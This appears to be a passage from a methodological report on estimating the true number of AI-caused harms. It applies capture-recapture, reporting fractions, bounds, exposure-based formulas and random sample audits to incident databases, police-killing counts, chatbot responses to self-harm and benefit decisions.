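The two-list formula gives 590 × 590 ÷ 251, or about 1,390 failures, but the true number is 10,000. The overlap consists almost entirely of visible failures, so the formula mostly estimates how many visible failures are missing. Each database recorded only 6% of all failures, but an analyst might conclude that coverage was fairly good because each contained more than 40% of the estimated total.

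Estimating the two groups separately would help in principle. The estimate for visible failures would be exactly 1,000. But the two databases would be expected to share only about one embedded failure, and the estimate for that group depends heavily on the exact number. Chapman's formula would give 8,280 if they shared none, about 4,140 if they shared one, and about 2,760 if they shared two. The analyst would also need to know which entries involved embedded systems, and news stories often don't describe a system well enough to tell.

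Adding a third database with the same blind spots wouldn't help much either. If it were as likely as the other two to record each failure, Chao's minimum estimate would be about 1,500, and a log-linear model with terms for every pair of databases would give about 1,750.

If embedded failures had no chance of getting into the news, each database would hold 500 visible failures, with 250 in both. The estimate would be 1,000, which misses the other 9,000. No statistical model can use the lists to estimate how many events had no chance of being on any of them, because the lists would look the same whether there were none or a million. An analyst can only assume a number or find another source.

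AIAAIC would be a poor choice for a third list because, as Agarwal and Nene note, its reporting process is similar to the AI Incident Database's.

Finding the overlap takes a lot of work. To combine the three databases, Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's reports for real harm caused by AI, then grouped records of the same event, including later lawsuits and investigations. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. Counting each lawsuit as a new event would have hidden many true matches and made any capture-recapture estimate too high.

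Incidents also differ in how many people they harm. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded, and treats the number of deaths in each missing incident as a separate unknown. An estimate of harm from AI would need to do the same, since one missing entry could be a single bad medical note or a failure as large as MiDAS.

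### How many people do American police kill?

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, applied the two-list method to killings by police. Coordinators in each state compiled the bureau's own list, and in 2011 those in 26 states relied solely on the media to find cases. The other list came from homicide reports that police forces voluntarily send to the FBI.

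For 2003–2009 and 2011, the bureau's list had 3,620 deaths and the FBI's had 3,385. An estimated 1,681 were on both. The simple formula gives a total of about 7,290 deaths. Banks and colleagues instead made a separate estimate for each combination of age group and race, so that deaths within each group would have more equal chances of being recorded. These estimates added up to 7,427 deaths, of which 2,103 (28%) were on neither list.

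Matching was difficult because the lists had no names or identity numbers in common. Two records could match only if they agreed on the police agency, the year and the person's sex. A program then compared dates, ages and race, and chose among uncertain pairs at random, with the chance of choosing a pair proportional to its similarity. Repeating this 1,000 times changed the bureau's estimated share of deaths by less than two percentage points, so uncertain matches of this kind weren't a major source of error. Wrong agency codes could have been a major source, but nobody knew how common they were.

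Banks, Couzens and Planty note in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* that the lists weren't fully independent, because some state coordinators used the same reporting channels as the FBI. Many police agencies appeared on neither list, and the figure of 7,427 is based on the assumption that these agencies killed nobody. If they had as many deaths as the agencies that reported, the total would be 9,937.

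An estimate that was too low was still useful to the bureau, which wanted to know whether its list was complete enough to serve as a national count. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the list contained only 49% of deaths, so it was not complete enough.

On the day the bureau published the study, Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, praised its care but argued that readers should treat the total as a bare minimum. Both are statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which estimates deaths in armed conflicts. They pointed out that a killing that attracts reporters is probably also more likely to reach the FBI, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

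Lum and Ball then tried to measure the effect using earlier work in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. Each country had three or more lists of killings, so they could estimate how strongly each pair of lists was associated. Depending on the country, 68% to 93% of the pairs overlapped more than independent lists would. When Lum and Ball applied similar levels of dependence to the American lists, the estimated total rose to about 10,000, with 47% of deaths on neither list. That dependence corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 2.4.

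This total is close to the bureau's upper figure of 9,937, but the two correct for different problems. Lum and Ball's figure leaves out agencies that reported to neither list, so the true number could be higher. However, lists from countries at war may not overlap in the same way as lists from American police forces. The Colombian data are the best comparison because they include one list from the police and another from media and non-governmental reports.

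News can cover some kinds of death very well. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the Guardian newspaper's database of police killings in 2015 with official death certificates. It found 487 deaths in both, 599 only in the Guardian's data and 36 only in the certificates, and estimated that 44 were in neither. The Guardian's data therefore included 93% of the estimated total of 1,166 deaths.

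That estimate is much less sensitive to dependence between the lists, because the Guardian's list included nearly all the deaths that the certificates identified. With an odds ratio of about 2.5, the highest that Feldman and colleagues considered plausible, the total rises only to 1,233. A *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compares their result with Lum and Ball's average of 1,250 a year, though the two cover different years.

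Even here, both lists could miss the same deaths, because journalists and the officials who complete death certificates rely partly on what the police tell them. The certificates missed 86% of the matched deaths that didn't involve a gun, compared with 53% of those that did. If the police said little about someone who died after a restraint, the death might appear on neither list.

Feldman and colleagues also cite evidence that several news-based databases of police killings contain almost identical cases. Comparing two of these databases would suggest that hardly any deaths were missing, whatever the true number. The death certificates were useful because someone fills one in whether or not a reporter covers the death.

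### Lists that depend less on the news

AI has no equivalent of a death certificate, but some records of harm begin without a journalist.

| List | How a case gets onto it | How it could distort the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | Someone sues or appeals | Lawsuits attract reporters, so the overlap with news may be too large |
| Complaints to an ombudsman or regulator | Someone objects to a decision, whether or not they know software was involved | People who complain may also be more willing to sue or talk to the press |
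| Audits | An auditor examines a system's decisions | Auditors may choose systems that are already in the news |
| Insurance claims | A company asks its insurer to cover a loss or a settlement | Confidential settlements may keep cases out of the news, so the overlap may be too small |

Complaints and insurance claims would probably make a better pair than two news databases, but they would need to cover the same population. Complaints about public benefits and claims from private lenders might not overlap at all, however complete each list was. Researchers would do better to choose one type of decision, such as refusals of housing benefit in one region, and find two lists that could each include any wrongful refusal. They would also need enough personal detail to match the cases, and legal permission to use it.

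Companies' filings to investors also don't originate from news reports. But the existing studies searched them only for known incidents, which can give *m*, the overlap, and not *n*₂, the total number of incidents in the filings. To get *n*₂, someone would have to search the filings without looking at the databases first, then compare the results with the databases.

A more reliable approach is to create one of the lists by random sampling. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls this an "anchor stream". Because the sample is chosen by chance alone, it is independent of the other list by design, even if that list favours conspicuous cases.

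Suppose a benefits office refused 10,000 claims last year, and complaints have already led it to identify 60 wrongful refusals. Reviewers now examine a random 500 refusals, or 5%, and find 20 wrongful ones, including three of the 60. The other 17 are new. Since the reviewers looked at one refusal in 20, those 17 represent about 340. Adding the 60 gives an estimate of 400 wrongful refusals. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) sets out the formula behind this:

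*N* = cases on the existing list + new cases in the sample ÷ fraction sampled.

An estimate that uses the known sampling fraction is often much more precise than one from Chapman's formula, because it doesn't rely on a small overlap. In this example, its 95% range is roughly 240 to 560. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 320, with a range from 75 to 560.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022), which developed the design for disease testing, lists the conditions the design requires. The sampling must not affect who gets onto the existing list, so the office should draw its sample after the complaint period closes. The office must be able to link the two sets of records, nearly all the selected cases must be available, and the reviewers must judge each case correctly.

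A random sample gives every refusal in the office's records a chance of being reviewed, including those nobody complained about. But if a reviewer can't tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one, the error will still be missing from both lists.

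## Estimating harm from use, error rates and sample audits

The quickest way to estimate how many failures occurred is to divide the number of reports by the reporting fraction. In the invented example of the six filters, that fraction was 0.29 for chatbot failures and 0.0015 for embedded ones, so 100 chatbot reports imply about 340 failures, while five reports about embedded systems imply about 3,300. The database has 20 times as many reports about chatbots as about embedded systems, even though embedded systems had nearly ten times as many failures.

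Dividing a count by the fraction of failures that get reported works only if someone has measured that fraction for that kind of failure in that database, and for AI almost nobody has. A fraction borrowed from another field can give badly wrong totals. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, which would mean multiplying every count by about 17. That would turn the 100 chatbot reports into about 1,700 failures, five times the true number, and the five embedded reports into about 85, one-fortieth of the true number. Chatbots would still seem to fail 20 times as often, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves comparisons as biased as before.

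The right multiplier can vary widely even for one symptom, one vaccine and one reporting system. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* compares counts of headaches after vaccination. One analysis of reports to VAERS, the American vaccine system, found 95 among 665,000 people, and another found at least 110 among 38,885. Studies that actively followed vaccinated people found far more, with 95 headaches among 526 people in one and 294 among 680 in another. The true rate was about 64 to 3,000 times the reported rate, depending on which figures you compare. Some of those headaches would have happened without the vaccine, but that can't explain why the two VAERS analyses differ by a factor of 20.

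Mengesha and colleagues try estimating the number of scam victims using a reporting rate from earlier fraud surveys. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggested that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that often uses AI-generated images or voices. Multiplying by 20 to account for victims who didn't complain gives about 1.24 million victims. But the average complaint involved a loss of more than $100,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than victims of small frauds. It is also unclear how many of these scams used AI. Only about 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, and multiplying that number by 20 would give about 90,000 victims.

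The fraction of incidents that get reported may not be stable, even for a highly visible system. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the AIID up to four incidents. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none), and delays in news coverage didn't explain the mismatch. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since such small counts vary by chance and the AIID also included Teslas and a few incidents outside California. Still, multiplying the AIID's monthly entries by a fixed number would have given very poor estimates of collisions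 in California.

### Ranges and bounds

An analyst who has only a rough idea of the reporting fraction can give a range. If between 0.05% and 0.5% of embedded failures reach the database, five reports imply 1,000 to 10,000 failures. The count of five is also partly due to chance, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 300 to 23,000.

Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to compare two totals. If between 10% and 50% of chatbot failures reach the database, the 100 chatbot reports imply 200 to 1,000 failures. Ignoring random variation, embedded systems would have failed at least as often. But if as many as 5% of embedded-system failures could reach the database, there might have been only 100 of them, and the reports would no longer be enough to tell which total was larger.

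In what economists call partial identification, researchers work out the range of answers that the data allow, whose ends are called bounds, then see how far each extra assumption narrows it. In an invented example, a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims. A thousand people appeal, and the tribunal finds that the office wrongly refused 300 of them. Nobody checks the other 9,000 refusals. Without assumptions about those 9,000, the total number of wrongful refusals lies between 300 and 9,300.

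If people who didn't appeal were no more likely to have a good case than those who did, at most 30% of the 9,000 were wrongful, and the upper bound falls to 3,000. The assumption is plausible, since a good case is a reason to appeal, but it would be wrong if the people the office treats worst are also the least able to challenge it. Anyone who doubts the assumption can use the wider bounds.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends such bounds for testing whether more automated systems do more harm. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, so for most embedded systems they will be very wide unless someone collects new data.

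### Starting from use instead of reports

An estimate can avoid the reporting fraction altogether by starting from how much people use a system:

harms = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm.

The last term can matter as much as the system's accuracy. Srivastava and Sah give the hypothetical example of a lender whose model makes 1,000 decisions a month and fails in 3% of them. The lender has 25.5 harmful incidents a month if 85% of those failures take effect without anyone stepping in, but only 4.5 if staff catch 85% of them. The same model causes almost six times as many harmful incidents in the first case, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

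The example assumes that every failure that takes effect causes harm, which would overstate the total if some errors are trivial or favour the applicant. It also values each incident at $50,000 in fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, which leaves out the applicants' losses.

Estimating a failure rate requires data from many uses, not just one disaster. Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They calculate that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. But they chose the case because it failed, so it can't show how often similar installations go well.

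Before estimating harm, an analyst has to decide exactly what to count. Mengesha and colleagues use a format called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). The analyst specifies a group of subjects with a particular opportunity for harm, then estimates how many risk events happen among them in a set period. The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

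Harm from self-driving cars is fairly easy to estimate because companies must report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported incidents with injury or property damage in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

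The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures, Waymo's 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using only one of them would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, a fall in either case. The true fall may be smaller, though, because a rule change in June 2025 reduced duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies.

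### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example in Mengesha and colleagues' paper is the much harder task of estimating how often chatbots respond poorly to Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Mengesha and colleagues found no complete figures, so they combined partial ones. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to all chatbots using shares of web traffic, and counted only the roughly 18% of users in the United States. They then applied an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that about 60% of such conversations got a poor response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

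| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly US chatbot users implied by the estimate | 51 million | 154 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's AIM | 1 | 3 |

The share of poor responses fell by nearly half, but their number rose by two-thirds because there were three times as many conversations. The rise doesn't depend much on how far the newer models improved. If use grew steadily through 2025, about 44% of the year's conversations had taken place by the end of July. Even if chatbots had given no poor responses after that, the total for 2025 would have been about 3.2 million, more than in 2024.

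The size of both totals is much less certain than the direction. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to draw poor responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Applying them to every conversation therefore probably overstates the number of poor responses. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut poor responses in real use by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

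The failure rate also depends on the test. The August 2025 version of OpenAI's model failed 23% of the time in that announcement's test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same version failed 13% of tests about self-harm intent and 20% of tests about self-harm instructions.

The 0.15% comes from one company, OpenAI, in October 2025, but the estimate applies it to every chatbot in every month from January 2024. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over that time, so any difference between chatbots matters more in the later figure. People may talk differently to Character AI, whose characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them. Even a low rate of false alarms can also distort a figure this small. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, about a third of the 0.15% could be mistakes, though the system must also miss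 some real cases.

Newer data don't help extend the estimate to 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses on difficult tests involving long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% safe, which would remove a third of the poor responses, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters.

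Dividing the databases' handful of cases by 4 million wouldn't give a reporting fraction, because most of those cases involve a death or physical self-harm, and a poor response doesn't necessarily lead to either. Estimating injuries would require knowing how often a poor response leads to self-harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate. If the rate were one in 1,000, the 4 million poor responses in the 2025 figure would mean 4,000 injuries. At one in 100,000, they would mean 40.

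Even the minimum estimate of harm from the databases needs checking by hand. The language model that searched the AIID attributed between 10,014 and 110,025 harms to the 12 matching entries it found for 2025. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries that weren't about particular victims. One of those entries was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

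Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error by giving each number an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. Using rough judgement, they chose two for the totals of poor responses and 1.5 for the numbers of conversations, then ran a simulation. It put about 59% of the weight on use rising while harm per use fell, 10% on both rising, and the rest on no clear conclusion. A factor of two is probably too small for the totals, since it wouldn't cover a failure rate that was ten times too high.

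### Auditing a random sample of decisions

An organisation that runs an embedded system usually knows how many decisions it has made, and it can estimate the rate of harmful errors by checking a sample of them. In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a score to help make 2 million claim decisions in a year. Reviewers examine 400 chosen at random and find six in which the score led to a harmful error. That rate of 1.5% implies 30,000 harmful errors across the year, with a 95% interval of about 11,000 to 65,000 (0.55% to 3.2%).

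An audit like this also reveals the reporting fraction. If the ombudsman had received 60 complaints about these errors, the fraction would be about 0.2%, with a range of 0.09% to 0.55%. The agency could use it to interpret next year's complaints if people were still as willing to complain. It would be of little use for interpreting complaints against a bank.

Checking four times as many decisions roughly halves the width of the interval. With 24 harmful errors among 1,600 decisions, the estimate would still be 30,000, but the interval would be about 19,000 to 44,000. The total number of decisions hardly affects how precisely a sample measures the error rate, so a sample of 400 is about as precise for an office that decides 20,000 claims as for one that decides 2 million.

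If the reviewers find no harmful errors among the 400 decisions, the rate could still be well above zero. By the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the true rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, because a system with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting *n* decisions in a row right. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, so the agency could still be making up to 15,000 harmful errors a year. To show that it makes no more than 200 a year, reviewers would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding a harmful error.

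Most randomly chosen files contain no error, so auditors often check a larger share of the cases they consider risky and then have to weight the results. Suppose the score flags 100,000 of the 2 million claims, and reviewers examine 200 flagged claims and 200 unflagged ones.

| | Claims | Checked | Harmful errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10,000 |
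| Unflagged | 1,900,000 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 9,500 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 400 | 21 | 19,500 |

Someone who ignored the weights would divide 21 by 400, get 5.25%, and announce 105,000 harmful errors, more than five times the proper estimate.

Almost half of the estimated 19,500 harmful errors comes from a single error found among the unflagged claims. Finding one error in a sample of 200 is consistent with between about 240 and 52,000 harmful errors among all unflagged claims. Checking flagged claims is a good way to learn how a system fails, but an audit meant to estimate the total should mostly check unflagged claims, because they are the larger group. With these error rates, the most precise estimate from 400 checks would come from checking about 70 flagged claims and 330 unflagged ones.

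### When the auditors make mistakes

The intervals above assume that reviewers judge every file correctly. But when harmful errors are rare, reviewers' false alarms can outnumber the real errors, as can also happen in an automated search.

Suppose reviewers miss 20% of harmful errors and wrongly condemn 1% of sound decisions. Then

true rate = (rate found − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

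For the audit that found 1.5%, this gives (0.015 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or about 0.6%, which lowers the estimate from 30,000 harmful errors to about 13,000. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 1.5% of sound decisions, false alarms alone could account for all the errors they found.

Experts can disagree far more than this. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated chatbot responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Those conversations were difficult, and it should be easier to judge whether a benefit payment was wrongly calculated, but it may not be easier to judge whether the score contributed to the error.

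An agency can measure its reviewers' mistakes by mixing in files whose correct answer it already knows. It can also have two people judge each file separately and a third settle disagreements. Neither step helps if the file lacks the evidence that a decision was wrong.

### Total harm and excess harm

An estimated total of 30,000 harmful errors doesn't show whether the agency would do less harm without the score, because clerks make mistakes too. Excess harm is the harm beyond what the previous process would have caused. If clerks working alone would have made harmful errors in 1.2% of the same decisions, they would have made 24,000, and the excess would be 6,000. If their rate would have been 2%, the score prevents 10,000 harmful errors a year, even though it still causes or contributes to 30,000.

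The difference between two rates is harder to measure than either rate alone. Suppose the agency had also audited 400 decisions from the year before it installed the score and found eight harmful errors, or 2%. The best estimate would be that the score prevents 10,000 errors a year, but the 95% interval would run from about 46,000 fewer errors to 26,000 more. The two years may also differ in their claimants, rules or staffing. A fairer comparison would randomly assign some claims to clerks working without the score and check both groups the same way.

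An agency deciding whether to keep the score needs the excess, but one deciding how much to set aside for compensation needs the total, because someone who wrongly lost a benefit is owed the money whether or not a clerk would have made the same mistake. The total can also fall while harm to a particular group rises. If the score prevented 15,000 errors spread across all claimants but added 5,000 among recent immigrants, there would be 10,000 fewer errors overall, but the score would seriously discriminate against recent immigrants.

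Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. A rate of just over five incidents per million miles can't show whether the cars make roads safer unless it is compared with a rate for human drivers that counts minor scrapes in the same way. For chatbots, the comparison is with what people in distress would otherwise have done, such as calling a helpline or telling nobody. In the 2025 estimate, about 8 million conversations got an acceptable response, and some of those responses may have prevented harm.

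### Judging a published estimate

Claims about AI harm can spread faster than anyone checks them. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in the Guardian attributed to a "study" the finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. These questions help to test an estimate before repeating it:

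- **What does it count?** Database entries, faulty outputs, wrong decisions and injured people can differ by factors of thousands.
- **Does the exposure figure measure chances for harm?** Abraham and colleagues adjusted deepfake incidents for the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They acknowledge that this reflects how available the tools are, not how often anyone uses them on a victim.
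- **Where does the failure rate come from?** A random sample of real use is better than a test made of difficult cases, and one company's figures may not fit another's product.
- **How does it get from failures to harm?** If the estimate treats every error as harmful, it gives an upper limit at best.
- **Who could not appear in the data?** An audit of appeals leaves out people who gave up, and a survey of customers leaves out rejected applicants.
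- **Does the range cover more than chance?** A 95% interval usually ignores reviewers' mistakes and doubtful assumptions.
- **Is it total or excess harm?** If it is excess, check what the comparison was and whether anyone measured it.
- **What if the weakest number is wrong by a factor of ten?** If the conclusion would change, that number needs better evidence before anyone acts on the estimate.

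Sometimes an analyst should decline to give a number. Mengesha and colleagues decline when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree on one. They declined to estimate the number of Americans whom police wrongly arrest because of facial recognition. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, while journalists and lawyers document only a few wrongful arrests a year. Nobody has a full count of the searches by state and local police, who run most of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, gives no failure rates because it has no data on how much people use the agents.

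Abraham and colleagues suggest that when the data aren't good enough to estimate a rate, experts could assign each kind of harm to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". When software assigned phases using the AIID's self-driving incidents, they matched the phases based on California's mandatory reports in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. Abraham and colleagues did better by reading the entries themselves, and could tell when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. But they already knew that history, and it shows how much the companies drove rather than how dangerous the cars were.

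An analyst who declines to give an estimate can still publish the known minimum and name the most important missing figure. For facial recognition, a good start would be the number of arrests that began with a match, along with a random sample of those cases to check.
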